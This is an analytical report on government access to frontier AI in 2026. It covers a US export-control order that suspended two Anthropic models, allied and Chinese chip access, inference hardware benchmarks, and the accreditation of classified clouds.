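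On 12 June 2026 the American government showed that it could also cut off access to the models themselves. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign citizens living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the suspension on 13 June.

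The government published no criteria for the decision. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, reports traced the decision to the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who used this workaround could use the models to help find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, the more specialised model, without a licence to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign employees. Apart from them, only approved American institutions could use it. Foreign users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

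Businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their work lost access for 19 days and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order. Government users in allied countries lost access too, and President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. More chips would not have helped these users, because they reach the models through Anthropic's service and can't download a copy.

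The order also set a legal precedent. The United States had long restricted chip exports, but lawyers described this as its first use of export controls to limit access to a running model. Until then, a foreigner's use of American software over the internet had not generally counted as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the government to use the power again, and they note that other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems.

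### What allies can do for themselves

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, published their paper in August in response to the June order. They argue that few countries can afford to train frontier models, because the cost of the best ones grows two to three and a half times each year. More countries could run models on their own machines and control their own data. They recommend that these countries do so, negotiate guarantees of access with the United States, and share computing capacity with their neighbours.

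They propose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as insurance against another suspension. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested one of them, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

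A country that switched to Kimi K3 would therefore keep a useful model but lose a good deal of ability in cyber security, the use that most concerns Woodward and Rogoyski. It would also rely on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models, and the Chinese government could stop them. It would still need accelerators to run the model. Most allies would have to buy these from Nvidia, with American permission, and wait in the same queue as other buyers.

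Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison explains why allies want an alternative, but it understates the difficulty, because a frontier model may fall behind in months while a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

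Meanwhile, European governments are using American clouds more. In September 2026 AWS became the first cloud company approved to handle NATO Restricted information in every member state. According to *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026), Spain's National Cryptologic Centre assessed AWS's services against NATO's security requirements, and NATO accepted the findings for the whole alliance. AWS says customers can now build systems for this information in any of its 15 cloud regions in NATO countries, seven of which are in mainland Europe.

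The approval saves time and paperwork, but it covers less than the headlines suggested. NATO Restricted is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, so the approval doesn't cover secret material. It applies only to Amazon's part of a system, so each customer still needs accreditation for whatever it builds on top, and each government runs its own process. It also doesn't reserve any accelerators for allied users. Tucker (2026), in *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*, treated the approval as a sign of continuing dependence, which seems right. A ministry that moves its work to AWS gets a better-equipped cloud but becomes more exposed to decisions made in Washington.

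### China's limited access

China has less access to advanced chips than any American ally, because the United States has restricted sales to it since 2022 and its own industry cannot fill the gap. Huawei, its leading AI chipmaker, is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 is 73 times Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest American site. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting American chips in other countries, which the sales restrictions did not prevent. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole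 in November 2026. The new rule makes chip exporters and data centres check whether companies from restricted countries own or control their customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, and gives companies with sales under way 90 days to obtain them. American policy could also increase China's supply. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

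## Why some frontier models need Grace Blackwell racks

An agency facing a long wait for Grace Blackwells could in principle run its models on older Nvidia chips or on another company's. How well that works depends on how much memory the chips have, how fast they read it and how fast they pass data to one another. It also depends on software, because someone has to adapt a model to each kind of chip.

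### What limits inference

A language model consists mostly of weights (also called parameters), the numbers that the developer adjusted during training. Large models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. To answer quickly, the accelerators must hold all the weights in high-bandwidth memory. They also need room for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each token of every request in progress, including the question, any attached documents and the answer so far. Without it, the accelerators would have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token.

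The cache can be large. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, the cache for 8,192 tokens of context takes up about 500 megabytes. At that rate, 128,000 tokens, roughly a long book, need nearly 8 gigabytes, and each user's request needs its own cache.

Inference has two phases, prefill followed by decoding. During prefill, the accelerators process all the input tokens together, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. During decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time. For each token, they must read the relevant weights and the request's whole cache from memory but do fairly little arithmetic with them, so the speed of reading memory usually limits how fast an answer appears.

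Operators serve many users at once because an accelerator that has read a weight can apply it to the next token of dozens of requests. Larger batches of requests lower the cost per token but slow each user's answer, so benchmarks compare chips at a fixed speed per user. Patel and colleagues found that a typical commercial provider of DeepSeek R1 delivered about 35 tokens a second to each user, faster than most people read.

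If a model's weights don't fit on one accelerator, engineers spread them over several, which must exchange results many times for every token. NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators, carries 900 gigabytes a second in each direction for each Blackwell chip, while the network between separate servers carries only 50 to 100. Before Blackwell, NVLink normally joined only the eight accelerators in one server.

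### Why the NVL72 rack suits large models

The NVL72 rack extends these fast links to 72 accelerators. According to a data sheet from the server maker Supermicro (2025), the rack has nine NVLink switches connecting 18 trays, each with four Blackwell accelerators and two Grace processors. Data can pass between any two accelerators through a single switch. The Grace processors provide up to 17 terabytes of slower, ordinary memory, which can hold caches that aren't needed at the moment.

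This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which most frontier developers now build. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This reduces arithmetic and memory reads, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

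Engineers place the experts on different chips. With eight chips, each one holds 32 experts per layer, and with 64, each holds four. Spreading the experts out leaves more room on each chip for caches and brings each expert tokens from more users, so one read of its weights produces more output. But in each of these layers, the system must send every token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers, so one token can require more than a hundred exchanges. If the experts are on several eight-chip servers, many of these exchanges go over the slower network, while in an NVL72 rack they can all use NVLink.

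Developers also save memory by storing each weight less precisely. Moving from 8 bits to 4 halves both the memory the weights take up and the data the chip must read, but it leaves only 16 possible values for each number instead of 256. Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, at twice their 8-bit speed according to Nvidia's specifications. Hopper chips can store 4-bit weights but must convert them to another format before calculating, so they save memory but don't gain the extra arithmetic speed. The rounding may reduce accuracy. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8, but their test was so easy that it could have hidden a larger loss.

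Low precision is more a reason to use Blackwell chips in general than to use the rack. An eight-chip Blackwell server can also use 4-bit numbers, which make a model smaller, so it needs fewer chips. Low precision does make the rack's fast links more useful, because each chip finishes its arithmetic sooner and exchanging data then takes up a larger share of the time.

### A worked example

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so this example uses a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, 100 billion of which are used for each token. Its weights take up 2 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, or 1 terabyte at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat bigger. For example, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at exactly 4 bits each, but its 4-bit file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron.

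The table uses Nvidia's H100 specifications, multiplied by eight for a server, and Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 NVL72.

| | Eight-chip H100 server | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 0.64 terabytes | 13.4 terabytes |
| Memory reading speed | 26.8 terabytes a second | 576 terabytes a second |
| NVLink speed per accelerator, both directions together | 0.9 terabytes a second | 1.8 terabytes a second |
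| Peak 8-bit calculations a second | 32 quadrillion | 720 quadrillion |
| Peak 4-bit calculations a second | None listed | 1,440 quadrillion |

The model needs at least four H100 servers at 8 bits and at least two at 4 bits. On a Grace Blackwell rack, it takes up 15% of the memory at 8 bits and about 7% at 4 bits.

For a single user, the maximum speed is the rate at which the chips read memory divided by the size of the active weights. At 8 bits, the active weights are 100 gigabytes. Four H100 servers together read 107 terabytes a second, so they could produce at most about 1,070 tokens a second, compared with 5,760 for a Grace Blackwell rack. At 4 bits, the weights are half the size, so two H100 servers could reach the same 1,070 and the rack could reach 11,520. Real systems are far slower, because the calculation assumes that the chips share the reading equally and exchange data instantly.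 But the H100 limit is about thirty times the 35 tokens a second that commercial users were getting, so reading speed alone doesn't rule out the older chips.

The machines differ more in how many people they can serve. At 8 bits, the four H100 servers have 0.56 terabytes left for caches. If the model's cache grows at the same rate as DeepSeek R1's, that is enough for about 70 requests of 128,000 tokens each. The rack has 11.4 terabytes left, enough for about 1,460. With their memory full, both systems could read all of it about 42 times a second, so each user would get at most 42 tokens a second. Across all users, the H100s could produce about 3,000 tokens a second and the rack about 63,000, which is about nine times as many per accelerator.

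Much of that gap comes from the space the weights occupy. Nine H100 servers, which have as many accelerators as the rack, could hold about 480 of these requests after loading the weights, a third as many as the rack. This calculation leaves out the slow network between the servers, which would reduce their output.

Real models run into the same limits. Kimi K3's weights need slightly more memory than the 1,536 gigabytes in an eight-chip server of B200s, the ordinary Blackwell chips without Grace processors. Umans, a company that runs the model for customers, says in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that it needs at least two such servers or one server of B300s, which have more memory. Extra memory can increase the room for caches disproportionately, because the weights take up the same amount on either server. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of 1.6 trillion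 parameters, and found room for about 43 million tokens of context on a B300 server and 22 million on a B200 server, although the B300 has only 50% more memory.

### What the benchmarks found

SemiAnalysis runs the most detailed public comparison, InferenceX, and publishes its settings and results. Nvidia and AMD lend machines and help tune the software, so the results don't depend only on the chips. Nvidia says that in the first round, in October 2025, Blackwell's cost per token was one-fifteenth that of the previous generation.

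In the February 2026 round, Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 on random text, using nearly 1,000 accelerators. At 116 tokens a second per user, a GB300 rack working at 4 bits performed up to 100 times as well as H100s working at 8 bits, even though the H100s used advanced techniques for spreading the model over several servers. After adjusting for Blackwell's higher cost, the advantage was 65-fold at that speed and 9.7-fold at 40 tokens a second. The smaller figure is a better guide for most users because commercial providers offered speeds close to 40 tokens a second.

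The same tests separated the benefit of the rack from that of the Blackwell chip. At 60 tokens a second per user, each accelerator in a GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token. Operators have to use small batches to reach that speed, and the eight chips in an ordinary server can handle those without using the slow network between servers.

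Random text poorly represents an AI agent's requests, which mostly repeat the same context at every step. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues introduced a test that replays 393 of their firm's own Claude Code sessions, with up to a million tokens of context. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives results from this test at 50 tokens per second per user, with every chip running at 4-bit precision.

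| Accelerator | Machine | Tokens a second per accelerator | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 72-chip rack | 8,047 | $0.08 |
| B300 | Eight-chip servers | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| GB200 | 72-chip rack | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| B200 | Eight-chip servers | 3,976 | $0.12 |
| AMD MI355X | Eight-chip servers | 1,622 | $0.26 |

Kimi K3 is as large as any open-weight model in these tests, yet a B300 without a Grace processor beat the GB200 rack. For this workload, more memory on each chip helped more than the rack's extra links. An agency that couldn't power or cool an NVL72 could have got most of the benefit of Blackwell chips in ordinary servers, if the model's developer supported them.

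Some models are cheaper to run on smaller servers than on a rack. For MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters, eight-chip Blackwell servers gave more output per dollar than either the GB200 or GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to a bottleneck in the software that directs requests within the rack. Smaller servers also tend to be cheaper when answers must be very fast. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user costs $1.41 per million tokens on a B300, $2.10 on a GB300 rack and $5.92 on a GB200 rack.

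The results for Hopper vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* reports that, with Kimi K3 running at 107 tokens a second per user, throughput was 70 tokens a second per H200, at a cost of $4.85 per million tokens. A GB300 reached 11,814 tokens a second at $0.054 per million, about 90 times cheaper. But the H200s were handling only about one request at a time, on software that hadn't been tuned for them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes Hopper's poor results more to this lack of engineering work than to the chip, and notes that Hopper served DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept improving the software.

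Findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro support that explanation. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s running the model for few users were competitive with B200s on performance per dollar when both used the same serving software. With many users, the H200s ran short of memory and the delays became unreasonable.

Where both generations have good software, Blackwell chips are usually 3 to 12 times cheaper per token than Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* site lists B200s as 2.7 to 3 times cheaper per token than H200s on Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which have a trillion parameters, and 4 to 8 times cheaper than H100s on MiniMax M2.5. On Qwen3.5, a B300 produced 12 times as many tokens per dollar as an H100. On GLM-5, the Blackwell hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.2 at the peak, and the switch to 4-bit numbers contributed a further factor of 2.4 to 3.

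Other benchmarks show broadly similar results, but they are less useful here. In a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, a GB300 rack supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s, according to Nvidia. That would matter to a secure site with a fixed supply of electricity. MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, lacks some results for rival chips. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reported that in the April 2026 round Google did not enter its current chip and AMD submitted no result for DeepSeek R1.

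### Rival chips and smaller models

AMD's MI355X has about as much memory as a B300, but its performance depends heavily on software. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* found in November 2026 that GLM 5.2 and 5.3, which have 744 billion parameters, cost about the same to run on AMD's and Nvidia's chips, at $0.028 per million tokens on the MI355X, $0.029 on the B200 and $0.030 on the B300. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) put AMD ahead by about 30% on two of three open models. But in the August tests of Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's chips performed more than 20 times better than AMD's.

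Software changes alone raised the output of AMD's MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Pro from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip in 26 days, according to SemiAnalysis. A poor result soon after a model's release is therefore weak evidence of what a chip can eventually do. But AMD still lacked a rival to the NVL72. In February, Patel and colleagues expected customers to begin using AMD's first 72-chip rack in production by the second quarter of 2027.

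Google and Amazon already had large systems of tightly linked chips. Google runs its Gemini models mainly on its own TPUs, and SemiAnalysis has reported that TPUs deliver up to 50% better performance per dollar. Patel and colleagues wrote that Claude Code ran in production on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. If AWS installed enough Trainium chips on the classified networks it runs for the agencies, Claude could in principle run there without Nvidia accelerators.

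OpenAI has also run some of its models on hardware other than Nvidia's. In August 2026 it began serving GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers on Cerebras chips, at up to 750 tokens a second (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). The same month, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* described a chip the company had designed for itself. Neither chip would have helped an agency in May, but they show that OpenAI can move a leading model to different hardware when it has a reason to.

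Hardware for smaller models is much easier to find. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b comes in a 4-bit format and fits on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, Nvidia says, so one H100 can hold it. An agency can copy such a model onto a classified network without waiting for new racks. The model would be less capable than the newest ChatGPT. It may be good enough for translating or sorting documents, but not for the hardest work.

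### Whether the newest ChatGPT models "require" the chip

The May article in The Philadelphia Inquirer used the word "require" for ChatGPT but not for Anthropic's Mythos, which runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on an unnamed earlier generation. "Require" could mean that ChatGPT's models cannot run on other chips, that they run too slowly or expensively on them, or that OpenAI has not adapted the models to them.

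The models can probably still run without Grace Blackwell racks. Engineers can spread a model over more servers if it doesn't fit on one, and SemiAnalysis got a model of 2.8 trillion parameters working on H200s. OpenAI deployed GPT-5.2 partly on Hopper in December 2025. A classified site might have too few servers to hold a newer model, or too slow a network between them, but more Hopper servers or a better network could fix that.

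Mythos is further evidence against a strict limit. Quilici and colleagues estimate that Mythos and Kimi K3 are in the same size range. If that estimate is right, a model with trillions of parameters can run on the older chips, and ChatGPT would have to be much larger, or built very differently, for its size to explain the requirement for Grace Blackwell racks. This evidence is only suggestive because Anthropic has not published Mythos's size.

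Speed and cost are more plausible obstacles, though they depend on how many people want to use the model. The Pentagon's AI agents were handling 894 million tokens a day in May, or about 10,300 a second. At the low rate SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, this would take about 150 H200s, or 19 eight-chip servers, and cost around $4,300 a day, which the Pentagon could easily afford. One accelerator's share of a GB300 rack's output would cover the same load. These figures are rough, because demand has peaks and SemiAnalysis counts input tokens reused from cache, which the Pentagon's total may not include. They suggest that a small group of analysts could have put up with Hopper chips, but an agency that wanted agents for everyone would soon have run out of older machines.

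The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had prepared its newest models only for Blackwell. It served GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200 racks, so it had no commercial need for a Hopper version. To make one, its engineers would have to write and tune new kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. They might also have to change the number format, check that the answers were still as good, and maintain a second version for a small customer. Anthropic already used chips from several companies, so it had more reason to keep its models portable. This could explain the difference between ChatGPT and Mythos even if they are about the same size.

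OpenAI's later statements fit this explanation. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) quotes the company's inference lead, Philippe Tillet, crediting Nvidia's tools and documentation with making OpenAI's models very good at programming Blackwell and Rubin chips. Tillet didn't mention Hopper. But this is weak evidence about the classified version of ChatGPT in May, because he was speaking in October, in an Nvidia publication, about a fast service for commercial customers.

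The hardware a developer recommends can also be far more than the minimum needed to run a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, yet Spheron ran its successor, whose file is the same size, on one server with eight B300s. The recommendation makes sense for a company with thousands of customers, but an agency with a few dozen users could manage with much less.

If adaptation was the main obstacle, an agency could have paid OpenAI to adapt a model to the agency's existing chips. The service would have been slower, and OpenAI would have had to repeat much of the work for each new model. That work may be getting cheaper, because Tillet says GPT-6 Astra can write fast kernels itself.

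## Why commercial data centres cannot simply serve classified networks

Amazon was already renting out Blackwell chips in its commercial data centres when the Times reported the agencies' shortage, but the agencies could not use those machines for classified work. Classified clouds run in physically separate data centres with stricter security rules, and companies can't quickly upgrade commercial sites to meet them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The delay comes partly from construction and partly from approvals, because the government has to approve the building, the people who work in it and the computer system.

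### Levels of government cloud

The American government has three main levels of classified information: confidential, secret and top secret (DW). Some top secret material is also "sensitive compartmented information", which officials may see only if they have approval for that subject. The Pentagon gives each cloud an "Impact Level" according to the data it may hold. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Breaking Defense (2026) describes Level 6 as covering secret data and Level 7 as a semi-official term. Intelligence agencies approve computer systems under their own rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503.

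| Information | Pentagon label | Amazon's government clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, including sensitive data | Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5 | GovCloud (2011) |
| Secret | Impact Level 6 | Secret-East (2017), Secret-West (2025) |
| Top secret | Informally, Impact Level 7 | Top Secret-East (2014), Top Secret-West |

Amazon owns and runs these clouds, and agencies rent capacity in them. AWS says Top Secret-East was the first air-gapped commercial cloud (one with no connection to outside networks) approved for classified work. Microsoft also runs a Top Secret cloud.

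Intelligence agencies buy much of their cloud capacity through the CIA. In 2013 Amazon won a $600 million CIA contract, C2S, to supply all of them. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle would compete for orders under its successor, C2E, over 15 years. C2E was worth "tens of billions" of dollars, according to procurement documents. Amazon was then the only company with all the security approvals the work needed, so the other winners could not yet do all of it. The NSA has a separate contract with Amazon, called Wild and Stormy.

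The Pentagon awarded its main cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, in 2022. Four large cloud companies share the contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*. In September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the Pentagon's networks, asked for offers for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years. Edwards (2026) reported in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* that the successor covers everything from unclassified data to top secret compartmented information.

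These sums are upper limits. Agencies commit most of the money only when they place orders, like the ones in DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders* (2026). A cloud company with a share of a $9 billion contract therefore takes a risk if it builds a new hall full of Blackwell racks early, because it has no assurance that anyone will rent it.

Approval for one kind of secret work doesn't automatically cover another. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, needs a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, which includes weapon designs. Amazon had been running a Secret cloud since 2017, but NNSA (2026) did not announce the first cloud with agency-wide approval for this category until 30 June 2026. The new cloud connects the agency's laboratories and factories, and will run simulations, engineering tools and some AI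 research. The agency hasn't published when it applied, so these dates don't show how long approval took.

The same week, Amazon opened its Secret cloud to defence contractors' own classified work, for which they had previously had to build and maintain secure computer rooms. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reported that Amazon had worked on the change with two Pentagon agencies in a "yearslong effort". Amazon says a contractor can now set up a classified system in days instead of months. If so, setup is quick once an approved building has machines in it, and most of the delay comes earlier.

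### From a purchase order to a working model

An agency that wants to run a frontier model on a Top Secret network first has to order the capacity. The CIA has cut its purchasing times from 12–24 months to less than six, according to an Amazon executive's account of remarks by CIA director John Ratcliffe, reported by GovCon Wire. An agency also needs approved money before it can sign a contract.

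The cloud company then needs a site with enough electricity. A conventional server rack commonly draws around 10 kilowatts, while an NVL72 rack draws about 120 or more. An older classified hall may have enough floor space for new racks but too little power. The company can ask for a larger grid connection, which may take years, or build elsewhere.

Grace Blackwell racks also need liquid cooling. Engineers have to install pipes, pumps and equipment to release the heat outside, and they need clearances or escorts if the hall already holds classified information. There is no public figure for how long it takes to convert a classified hall for these racks.

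Officials must accredit the building too. Top secret compartmented information has to stay inside a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, a sealed space that officials inspect for ways information could leak out. They check the walls, doors, alarms and cables, and anything that passes through the walls, including cooling pipes. A company can save time by planning for these rules from the start, but an existing commercial data centre may need rebuilding.

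The cloud company CoreWeave has large numbers of Nvidia chips, but in July 2026 it turned to the defence contractor Leidos for help in offering them to intelligence agencies. CoreWeave will put its AI cloud inside accredited data centres, and Leidos will handle accreditation and the security design. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, concluded that the constraint was "not chips but clearance". This is true of CoreWeave, but a company with accredited buildings might still be unable to get all the chips it wanted.

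It is hard to tell from public sources how long building and accreditation take together. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Amazon planned to open its Secret-West region by the end of the year. The region opened on 22 October, according to AWS (2025), a little over four months after it was announced. But Amazon must have started building well before the announcement, and it hasn't published a start date.

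An agency that started buying racks in May 2026 might not have had them ready until the spring of 2027, even if it already had a finished hall. Buying them would have taken up to six months at the CIA's stated pace, and making and installing them nearly six more. An agency without a hall would also have had to wait for construction, though a company can build the hall while Nvidia's suppliers make the chips.

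The data centre also needs staff with security clearances. A Top Secret clearance usually takes months to get, so companies compete for people who already have one. The model's developer may need cleared staff too. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will provide the Pentagon with cleared engineers on site and cleared researchers to monitor the safety of its models.

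OpenAI's agreement also allows the Pentagon to run ChatGPT only in the cloud and rules out putting models on "edge devices", such as computers in vehicles or weapons. OpenAI runs its own safety software alongside the model, including programs that check for forbidden uses, and keeps the right to update them. On an isolated network, someone has to bring in these updates as well as the model.

Officials next have to approve the computer system. For a cloud, DISA or an intelligence agency usually approves the cloud company's part first, and each customer then approves what it builds on top. Reviewers look at who can log in, how the system records users' actions, how it encrypts data and where its software came from. A second agency can reuse much of the first one's evidence, but it may still want its own tests.

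Staff can then check the model's weight files for malicious code and move them across the air gap, either on approved storage or through a one-way link. At one gigabyte a second, even Kimi K3's 4-bit file would take only 26 minutes to copy. Checking the files and guarding them against theft on the way probably takes longer, but no duration is public.

Staff must also bring in the software that runs the model and adapt it to the machines on the classified network. If something fails, the developer's engineers can't log in from their own offices to fix it. They need a cleared colleague inside, or a way to reproduce the fault outside without secret data.

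The best-documented example of the whole process is Microsoft's installation of OpenAI's GPT-4 on its Top Secret cloud, announced in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that no major language model had previously run completely cut off from the internet. According to Quartz, the project took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Pentagon staff still couldn't use the model because officials had yet to accredit it.

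Microsoft's project shows that a company can adapt existing machines for top secret work if it has a year or more. But the 18 months it took are not a reliable guide to how long the work would take in 2026, because Microsoft was doing it for the first time and must have started around November 2022, before GPT-4's public release.

### Model releases and the pace of approval

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 14 months before Microsoft announced the Top Secret version. Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, before the spy agencies could use the older model.

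Approval can take a long time even without secret data or an air gap. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT would soon follow. In June OpenAI still expected to be ready in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, nearly nine months after the site launched.

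In *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Tucker (2026) attributed the Pentagon's wait for its own version of ChatGPT at least partly to "months of security testing". A shortage of classified data centres can't explain the wait, because this version handles only unclassified data. While the Pentagon's staff waited, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

How far classified users fall behind depends on how many models officials can review at once, as well as how long each approval takes. Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months and approval takes nine. If officials start reviewing each model as soon as it comes out, the newest one available to users is always between nine and eleven months old. If they can review only one at a time, the first approved model is 18 months old when the next arrives. A second team of reviewers could therefore keep users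 much more up to date, even if each approval still took nine months.

Later versions should also need less work than the first, because the building, the staff and most of the system stay the same, so reviewers can concentrate on what has changed. There are no public figures for how long such an update takes on a Top Secret network, but it could take weeks if the new model runs on the same machines. If the model needs a new generation of chips, as the newest ChatGPT models reportedly did, the agency may have to rework the power supply and cooling.

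The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is evidence that replacing a model on classified networks can take months, not years. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered its staff to stop using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, and that Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system that uses Palantir's software, had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

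Michael had a reason to make the change sound easy, because the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court. He didn't say how old the replacement models were or which chips they ran on. Still, his figures suggest that officials can approve a model in less than half a year when it is a priority and the network already has machines that can run it.

Signing a contract is only the first step in putting AI on classified networks. In May the Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, that would bring AI to the department's secret and higher networks. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of them were still settling the details of their contracts. The list showed which companies had permission to supply classified networks, but not how many of their models were running there.

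### What isolation costs

A commercial cloud company can use the same accelerator for a bank in the morning and a film studio at night. An agency with isolated networks can't use an idle accelerator on its Secret network to process requests from its Top Secret one, so each network needs enough accelerators for its own busiest hours.

The table shows an invented agency with three networks. The figures are the number of racks each one needs at different times of day.

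| Network | Morning | Afternoon | Night | Racks to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 40 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Secret | 15 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Top Secret | 10 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 65 | 75 | 55 | 100 |

The agency never uses more than 75 racks at once, but it has to install 100. If the three periods are equally long, 35% of its racks are idle on average. With one shared pool of 75, only 13% would be idle. Isolation can also cause shortages. If the Top Secret network had only 20 racks, its analysts would be ten racks short every night while 30 were idle on the unclassified network.

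The agency could reduce the number further by installing 55 racks, keeping them busy all day, and renting ten more from the public cloud in the morning and 20 in the afternoon. It can use rented public cloud racks only for unclassified work.

This matters most in a crisis, when every network is busy at once and sharing capacity between them would help little. During the war with Iran, the Pentagon's network use quadrupled. A business facing a similar surge could have rented more machines for a few months, if willing to pay. An agency can use only the classified machines it already has, so it must either pay for spare capacity in peacetime or make its analysts wait.

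Every isolated network also needs its own copy of each model, even if few people use it. The hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters needs at least four GB300 accelerators just to hold its weights at 4 bits. Yet one accelerator's share of a rack's capacity could probably have met all the demand from the Pentagon's AI agents in May. An agency that offered three models of this size on both its Secret and Top Secret networks would need at least 24 accelerators, plus spares.

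Agencies can recover some of this waste by running urgent questions during the day and leaving slower jobs, such as searching years of intercepted messages, for the night. They can also put small models on networks with few users. The waste is small compared with the world's supply of chips. In the example, isolation increases the number of racks by a third. This makes the agency's order larger and its buildings more expensive, but it doesn't explain why the agency couldn't get the first 75 racks.

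### Working on unclassified networks

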